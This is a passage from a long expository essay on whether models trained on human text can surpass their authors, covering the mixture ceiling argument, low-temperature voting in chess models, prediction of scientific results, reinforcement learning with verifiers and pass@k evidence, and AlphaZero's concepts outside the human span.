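Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state that argument exactly. Suppose $k$ authors wrote the corpus, and author $i$ answers a question $x$ with $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. If every author is equally likely to have answered any given question, the answers in the corpus follow the mixture

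$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x).$$

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model becomes the mixture. Now score every answer, and let $R(f)$ be the average score of someone who answers according to $f$. An average score is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, so

$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

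If half the authors are right 80% of the time and the other half 40%, a model that perfectly predicts their text is right 60% of the time, which is as often as the average author and less often than the best.

In this setting the strong argument works. The mixture is a weighted average of the authors' probability distributions, so it lies in their convex hull, as premise 2 requires. The average score is a linear function of the distribution, so anything that scores higher than the best author lies outside the hull, as premise 3 requires. But the proof assumes that the model samples its answers from the unadjusted probabilities and that authors are equally likely to write about what they know and what they don't, and neither is true of language models in practice.

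### Five ways past the ceiling

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) describes five ways a model that only imitates people could still beat them.

The simplest way is by averaging out noise. People give different answers to the same question, and the error of their average answer is never larger than their average error. A model that consistently gives the average answer therefore does at least as well as the typical person.

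Specialisation helps because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the usual answer will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, but it will also sound like an astrologer on astrology. In Cunningham's model, if people wrote down their guesses about everything, the computer would probably learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on their own subject.

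The third mechanism, which Cunningham calls interpolation, combines what different people know. Take three unknown numbers, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. One person knows that $w_1+w_2+w_3=8$ and $w_1-w_2+w_3=4$. A second person knows the first of these equations and that $w_1+w_2-w_3=6$. Neither can work out $w_1-w_2-w_3$, but a computer that has read both people's equations can, because $w_1-w_2-w_3$ equals $4+6-8=2$.

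This is extrapolation in the hull sense, because the new question combines the three answered ones with weights of 1, 1 and −1, the same weights that put the point (4, 4) outside the triangle of nails. The hikers' trail was an example of combining knowledge inside the hull, so a model can outperform the people who wrote its training text both inside and outside the hull.

Cunningham points to abilities that few people combine, though he has no clear example of a question that a language model can answer and no human can. GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan, so it could presumably give some answers that no Catalan speaker knew. A model might also translate between two languages when no one speaks both.

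A model may also have better priors, meaning better expectations about which patterns to look for. If a corpus contained many astronomical observations with a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, a model might learn the cycle because it helps to predict the next observation. Cunningham notes that the model's answer would then depend on the wording of the prompt. The model would answer as an astronomer of the time would if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but it would use the cycle to complete a logbook entry that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

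The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use but can't state. Many people can recognise a persuasive text but can't write one. A model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for a text they would rate highly. In one experiment Cunningham cites, a model was trained on human ratings, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

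### Four grades of "superhuman"

How impressive this is depends on which human the model has to beat. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question, $\bar a$ the model's answer and $\hat a_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $n$, and let $E$ be the average over many questions. Cunningham distinguishes four grades:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weak:}\quad & E[(a-\bar a)^2]\le\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]\\
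\text{medium:}\quad & E[(a-\bar a)^2]\le E\big[(a-\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\hat a_i)^2\big]\\
\text{strong:}\quad & E[(a-\bar a)^2]\le\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]\\
\text{super-strong:}\quad & E[(a-\bar a)^2]\le E\big[\min_i\,(a-\hat a_i)^2\big]
\end{aligned}$$

In a quiz with numerical answers, a weakly superhuman model does at least as well as the typical member of a team. A medium one does at least as well as the average of the team's answers, and a strong one does at least as well as the team's best player. A super-strong model does at least as well as a team that always submits its closest answer to each question. The strong grade is not always harder to reach than the medium one. The average beats the best player if everyone's errors are independent and similar in size, but the best player may beat the average if most of the team shares a misconception.

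Cunningham thinks that noise and specialisation are enough for the first three grades, but that the super-strong grade requires combined knowledge, better priors or tacit knowledge. Averaging out noise isn't enough for that grade. If 100 people make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the squared error of their average is 1/100 of a typical person's, while the squared error of the closest guess is about 1/3,000 of a typical person's. Under the super-strong grade, that lucky guess counts as human performance, although nobody could have picked it out in advance. Specialisation isn't enough either, because copying the best specialist on every question can only match that specialist.

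If every question counts as a separate task, the super-strong grade comes closest to exceeding the human cognitive envelope. A model at the strong grade could outperform every living person even if some specialist could have given each of its answers.

### Taking the likeliest answer

A model can't average chess moves the way it can average heights or prices, but it can take a vote among them. Suppose every author finds the right move 60% of the time in any position and otherwise plays one of four wrong moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect predictor of their moves learns this distribution. If it draws its moves from this distribution, it gets ten positions in a row right about 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$), just as its authors do. It gets all ten right every time if it always plays the likeliest move.

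Users can choose anything between these two extremes with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{z}p(z)^{1/\tau}}$$

| Temperature | Chance of the right move | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 35% |
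| 0.25 | 99.7% | 97% |
| close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Lowering the temperature can take the model outside the convex hull that the ceiling argument relies on. If every author gives the right move a probability of 60%, every weighted average of the authors does too, so a player who finds the move 90% of the time is outside the hull. Lowering the temperature can also help when authors usually miss the right move. If they find it only 20% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over eight other moves, it is still twice as likely as any other move.

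This fails when authors share an error. Suppose that in one of the ten positions, 70% of the authors make the same wrong move and 30% find the right one. A model that always plays the most likely move gets that position wrong every time, so it never gets all ten right, though it still averages nine, compared with 5.7 for a typical author. But in a subject where most people believe the same wrong thing, always taking the most likely answer is worse than picking an author at random. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best author exactly when always taking the most likely answer does.

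### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the rule, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

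At a temperature of 0.001, where the models almost always pick the most likely continuation, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the researchers rate the first model at about 1450, still some 450 points above the best player it had learned from. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the explanation that the models avoided blunders at low temperature by choosing the move players make most often. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and if different players make different mistakes, no single blunder is the most likely move.

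The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three datasets and the comparison leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. Still, we would expect this result from the shared-error problem. Stronger players make fewer careless mistakes for a vote to remove, and their remaining mistakes may come from gaps in understanding that they all share.

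A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* mentions a similar effect in Maia, a family of chess programs, each trained on games by humans of a particular rating. At least the weaker ones reportedly play much better than the people they imitate.

None of these programs comes near the best human players. In Cunningham's terms, the two successful models are strongly superhuman compared with the people in their training data, but they don't exceed the human cognitive envelope for chess. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

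### Authors who know different things

The ceiling argument also depends on all authors being equally likely to write about every subject. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 55%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal texts and the cryptographer writes 90% of the cryptography texts, a model that draws from the mixture at a temperature of 1 scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.2$, or 83%. It beats both authors without voting. If each wrote only 10% of the texts in their own subject, the model would score 27%.

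Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the general condition for two authors $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be the average score of author $a$ on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the texts on that question that $a$ wrote. A model that reproduces the mixture can beat both only if

$$E_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

which means that the better author on a question tends to be the one who writes more about it.

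They tested this with an invented world of people, places and other entities linked by facts. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs about this world, wrote short paragraphs describing it, and the researchers trained small language models on those paragraphs. Because the names were fictional, the models couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else.

Voting worked very well when the experts made independent mistakes. Even if each expert had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always took the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

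In another experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, but knew some areas much better than others. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of the facts in an area wrote about each fact in that area with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=1$, an expert wrote nine times as often about an area with $s=0.9$ as about one with $s=0.1$. At $\alpha=0.8$, the two probabilities were 0.92 and 0.28, a ratio of only about three. The models did better the closer $\alpha$ was to 1, and with enough experts they became almost perfect.

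The hardest test required conclusions that no expert could have reached. For example, one author might know that the capital of Varn is Tolm and another that the mayor of Tolm is Ilsa Perk, but neither could name the mayor of Varn's capital. A model with 1 billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the paragraphs in many ways raised its score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised its score above 60%.

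Writing "Tolm" down splits the question into two, and some author knows the answer to each. Chain of thought brings a similar gain in multiplication. But a model won't necessarily combine the facts it needs, even when the corpus contains all of them. Abreu and colleagues' model missed nearly two thirds of these conclusions when it had to answer immediately, although each needed only two facts.

A scientific discovery may consist of joining facts from two distant fields, and these experiments show a small model doing something similar on a tiny scale. Abreu and colleagues exclude "skill discovery" from their framework, so their results don't cover abilities that no writer of the training data had even in part.

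### Text as a record of the world

Much of what people write records things they saw or measured, whereas the arguments so far treat the corpus as a collection of human opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, uses this to argue against the idea that human ability limits what a model can do. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

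Someone who picks the primes 1,009 and 2,003 needs only one multiplication to write "2,021,027 = 1,009 × 2,003". A model that has read only as far as the product has to factorise it to predict the rest. For primes with hundreds of digits, no publicly known method could do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky makes the same point about human errors. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make is harder than making it, because the prediction requires knowing a great deal about that person.

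His more practical example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists wrote it after running the experiment, but a model that has read the description of the method has to predict the outcome without running anything. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* applies the argument to chess. If the corpus contains games between copies of Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, a model needs to play at that level to predict the moves perfectly, even if a human posted the games. A commenter adds the example of share price records, which would take extraordinary ability to predict without error.

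*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing up cases of a new disease they don't understand. A patient who farmed bats comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record this, but a model that predicts each next symptom accurately needs something like a theory of the disease, which nobody has yet.

Training pushes a model to keep improving even after it predicts better than human experts. Suppose that, before an experiment, the best experts would give its true outcome a probability of 0.6. A model that matches them has a loss of $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51, on the words that state the outcome. If it can raise the probability to 0.9, its loss falls to about 0.11. The mixture argument can be valid and still leave room for superhuman prediction, because the model's target is the answer of an author who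 has already seen the result.

### A target need not be reached

A model won't necessarily acquire an ability just because training favours it. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic accepts that a perfect predictor of text would be extremely intelligent, but sees no reason to think that existing kinds of network could get anywhere near perfection with a realistic size and amount of data. The factorisation example supports the critic as much as Yudkowsky, because training has always favoured models that can factorise huge numbers and hasn't given them that ability.

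Yudkowsky replies that he was answering a narrower claim, that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. He is right to reject that claim. His argument removes a supposed limit on a model's ability, but it doesn't estimate how capable a model will become. A network has limited capacity, and most of the corpus is ordinary prose, where using that capacity for better grammar or a better memory for facts may lower the loss more than using it for a theory of chemistry.

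Another commenter passes on an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Even a model that is superhuman at predicting the next token may be unable to write long texts well, because each mistake becomes part of what it reads next. For example, a model analysing a chess game may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then continue as if it had been. Someone replied that people also make such slips and go back to fix them. A model can do this only if it notices its errors, and it may learn little about that from finished texts, which rarely show authors correcting themselves.

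### Predicting experiments and prices

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested the results-section example directly in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took 200 recent abstracts from a neuroscience journal and made a second version of each with a substantially different result. The 171 human experts identified the original 63.4% of the time, while the 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Even the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item were right 66.2% of the time.

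The researchers measured which version of each abstract a model predicted better as text, rather than asking it which version was correct. This measurement is very close to the training task. Base models also did slightly better than versions trained for conversation. Both facts fit Cunningham's point about Venus, that a model may predict the world better when it continues a record than when it answers a question.

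The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods, not just rejecting altered abstracts that sounded less natural. A check found no sign that they had memorised the abstracts. This is good evidence that models trained to predict text can beat specialists at a real scientific judgement, although choosing between two written outcomes is much easier than saying what will happen.

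Harder versions of the task give less impressive results. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which required a number or an explanation as the answer. Models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models stayed near 20% however confident they said they were. A laboratory that wants to skip an experiment needs to know which predictions are reliable, so the experts were more useful here than the best models, despite scoring slightly lower.

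*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better, even when a program found relevant papers for them.

Share prices are an even harder case. In *PriceSeer* (2026), which tests models on live markets, the best models had an average hit rate of just over 0.5. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that, with simple prompts, models classified shares only marginally better than chance, though structured prompts and human oversight improved their results. These results are weak evidence of a limit specific to language models, because share prices are hard for anyone to predict. If a pattern in past prices reliably predicted tomorrow's, traders would act on it until it disappeared, and some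 of tomorrow's news is unknown to everyone today.

By November 2026, much stronger models could search the web, run simulations and work for hours before making a prediction. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 of them to rank laboratory experiments by outcome, for example ordering 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.48, depending on the model and its settings. These tasks were selected partly for difficulty, mainly using trial runs of GPT-6 Astra, and this selection probably lowered the scores.

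Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, so no model could have read the results. Twelve of the 13 combinations of model and settings still ranked these experiments significantly better than chance, so the models can partly predict the results of experiments they haven't seen. More computation didn't detectably improve GPT-6 Astra's rankings, even though it ran nearly five times as long at maximum effort as at medium.

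The models' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to shared assumptions that an outcome will steadily rise or fall as some property changes. Taking a vote among these models would keep the errors they share, just as a vote among chess players would keep the mistake in the chess trap that catches most of them.

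## Does learning by trial and error take a model beyond its human data?

Trial and error can correct a shared mistake that a majority vote would preserve. In the chess position where 70% of the authors play the same wrong move, a program that tries both moves many times and counts its wins will learn to choose the right one. Reinforcement learning with a verifier applies this idea to language models. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

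### How a verifier trains a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the usual procedure. The model receives a problem, such as a competition question in mathematics, and writes several attempts at it. The verifier gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, the training program then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

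$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If one attempt in eight is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. The program adjusts the network to make the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to other problems.

If all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Training can reinforce a right answer only after the model has produced one.

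The verifier adds information because its verdict on a new attempt is not in the corpus. When a model writes a new program, no human text records whether that program passes its tests. Each verdict adds little information, however. If an attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the verdict carries $-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average, which is 1 bit at $p=1/2$ but only about 0.011 bits at $p=1/1{,}000$. People also still choose the problems, and for many mathematics questions they supply the answer that the verifier checks against, though not the steps that lead to it.

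### Possible answers and affordable answers

Softmax gives every token some probability, so even before trial-and-error training starts, the base model gives some probability to any proof short enough for it to write. Some critics argue that this training can only reshuffle what the base model already contains. That is true in this sense, but it doesn't rule out the model going beyond its human data.

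Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the training goal as the expected reward minus an optional penalty for moving away from the starting model $q$. With the penalty included, the ideal solution for a single question has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}$$

Here $R(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The solution multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$. A right answer with probability zero would stay at zero, but one with probability one in a million would rise to about one half if $e^{\beta}$ were a million.

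To move towards that solution, training has to come across the answer, and this is where cost becomes the barrier. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

When $s$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% in 1,000 attempts and 63% in a million. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts use a billion tokens for one problem. Some answers are far rarer. A program that picked 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular sequence about once in $10^{94}$ attempts.

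A model can sometimes avoid the long search by practising on easier problems. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the long solution 12% of the time, without first having to find it by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the exponential decline in success as steps are added a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that training overcomes it by improving steps the model can already perform. The formula for the ideal solution doesn't account for this because it treats each question separately, whereas the model uses the same network for all of them.

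### The evidence that training only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Most of them measure ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. To estimate it, they sample $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ right ones, and average over all problems:

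$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no right answer. With two right answers in a sample of ten, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain neither, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 on the two problems rises from 10.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

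Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters trailed its trained version at first but led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
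|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, one model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, on reasoning that a stronger model wrote, stayed clearly ahead of its base model even with many attempts. A network of that size could therefore hold abilities that its base model lacked, but reinforcement learning hadn't provided them.

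The table also suggests that the later stages of training were too narrow. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on new ones. Pass@256 didn't decline with every training method, though. Three of the six methods that Yue and colleagues compared finished very slightly above the base model on the new problems.

Wu and colleagues counted individual questions solved instead of comparing averages. They tested ProRL, a method of unusually long reinforcement learning, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The second version of the trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model solved at least once. Both solved another 2,388. In one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt from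 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle at least once when allowed 2,048 attempts.

But ProRL's starting model wasn't a base model. It had already been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning. ProRL added little to that model, but this is weak evidence about what human text alone had made possible.

Lucky guesses are also a problem with this many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. They also found that trained models give a narrower range of final answers, so some of the questions that only the starting model solved may have been lucky guesses.

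To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest questions. For 24 of 25 questions in one test, they found at least one sound solution from the base model. But one of the two solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The question is how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and the difference between the two sums is still 1,119, so the final answer of 73 is right. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there, so guessing can't explain all of it.

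### The evidence that training adds skills

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argued in 2025 that base models catch up only in subjects where they were already well trained, and that long training expands a model's reasoning in other subjects. The retest by Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, gives this some support. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of the second version's successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead of its starting model even at the largest number of attempts.

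In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, one function collapses repeated letters, and another puts angle marks around every character. Applying them to "aab" in that order gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

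The researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter model to apply each function separately. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only the final answer. They tested the model on functions that had not appeared in this second stage. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions, and from about 1% to 15% on problems with four. When the second stage used only single functions, accuracy on problems with three or more stayed near zero. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the two-function problems barely improved its accuracy on three-function problems.

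This may explain why Sun and colleagues' model gained so little on problems that needed two mathematical skills. It was trained on each skill separately and never rewarded for combining them. Yuan and colleagues also found that, with many attempts per problem, the starting model caught up with the trained model on easy problems but not on those it almost never solved. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide a new skill, and they call the resulting confusion a "reranking illusion".

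Work published in 2026 supports both sides:

- *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a transformer whose entire training data the researchers knew. Reinforcement learning enabled it to solve new problems that the earlier version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to link calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if earlier training had included two-part examples. Without them, it brought no improvement.
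- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests.
- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one.

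*Select and Improve* notes that its result is in tension with the string experiment. The results may differ because a first success was harder to find in one study than in the other. In the string experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve already. *Select and Improve* rewarded chains of three to five parts, and a model that has never linked two parts may produce almost no right answers to reinforce.

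*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) defends the sharpening view with a model of about one billion parameters. Between the first and last of 13 saved versions, the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first try, and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. Bangera and Gupta take the 256-try result as proof that the knowledge was already there. The first version could indeed solve most of the problems, but the rise to 96.9% is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and it fits at least as well with some new ability. Bangera and Gupta's better evidence is their finding that the network's internal states became no better at revealing planted reasoning errors. But training had changed this model so little that there may have been little to detect.

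Together, these experiments make it hard to defend the claim that reinforcement learning never adds skills. It can teach a model to combine steps it already knows, if the training rewards combinations and the model sometimes succeeds. On ordinary mathematics tests, where base models already succeed often given enough attempts, it mostly makes models more reliable, and careless training makes them lose some rare solutions. Most of the models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so the balance between new skills and reliability could differ in the much larger models that leading companies train.

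### What pass@k leaves out

A high pass@k for a base model shows that it can produce right answers within k attempts, but a score of zero doesn't rule out success with more attempts. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used a common one that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. An answer that needs one of those tokens will never appear, even though the network gives it a probability above zero.

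Pass@k also doesn't measure how useful a model is. Someone with 256 answers and no way to check them can't tell which one to use, so getting the right answer on the first attempt instead of the 256th is a large practical gain, even if it adds no new ability.

More importantly for the strong argument, pass@k comparisons measure a trained model against its base model, not against people. Suppose a base model writes a valid proof of an unsolved conjecture once in a million attempts, and a proof checker picks it out. The proof is new to humans, even though reinforcement learning has added nothing to the model. So even if reinforcement learning only made answers that base models can already produce more likely, that would not limit models to what humans have thought.

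### Games learned without human examples

In board games, programs have clearly gone beyond human play. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go from human games and then from playing against itself. In 2016 it played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised him and the commentators. The move was very strong, and players had not considered such a move in that position.

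Its successor AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to look ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search, and training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network then makes the search better. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level with no human games to interpolate between.

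AlphaZero still ended up with a partly familiar kind of chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read from the trained network. Human players and the program face the same rules, and some ideas are useful for winning no matter who is playing.

### Measuring what human games leave out

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and humans don't. Their first measurement is close to a direct test of whether a program has gone outside the space of human examples.

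Researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the numbers each position produced in a given layer. They did the same with positions from AlphaZero's own games, then computed the rank of each set, the number of independent directions in it. The span of a set is everything that can be reached by adding and subtracting multiples of its points. For example, the points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the floor of a room, and anything above the floor lies outside their span.

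The span of a set of points contains their convex hull, because a weighted average is one kind of weighted sum. A point outside the span is therefore also outside the hull, and no weighted sum of the points can produce it, even with negative weights. Leaving the span is a much harder test than leaving the hull, which ordinary new data does all the time.

In layer 19, which has 16,384 dimensions, the human positions spanned 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's spanned 8,269, so at least 412 of AlphaZero's dimensions lay outside the human span. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the human positions spanned 6,544 dimensions and AlphaZero's spanned 6,771. The raw inputs had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans, so AlphaZero's positions were not more varied as arrangements of pieces.

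The measurement has two weaknesses. First, it uses AlphaZero's own representation, and a network trained on its own games may draw finer distinctions among positions typical of those games. Second, although the researchers chose more positions than dimensions, more human games could still add new directions. The gap is about 5% of AlphaZero's total, and a larger or more varied sample of human games might close part of it.

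To find individual ideas in this extra space, Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's space along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

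$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's internal states at step $t$ of the better and the worse line. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met all the conditions, they chose one that used few of the values in the network's internal state, and treated it as a candidate concept.

Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts for usefulness and then for novelty. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves in positions involving a concept, could learn that concept from examples and apply it to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept, once from the main directions in human games and once from those in AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors. For example,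 if the human directions span the floor of a room and the concept is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the best human approximation is (0.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's directions also include height, so their error is zero. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, so it could still lie partly within the human span. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

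Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
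| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough that, several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised the grandmasters.

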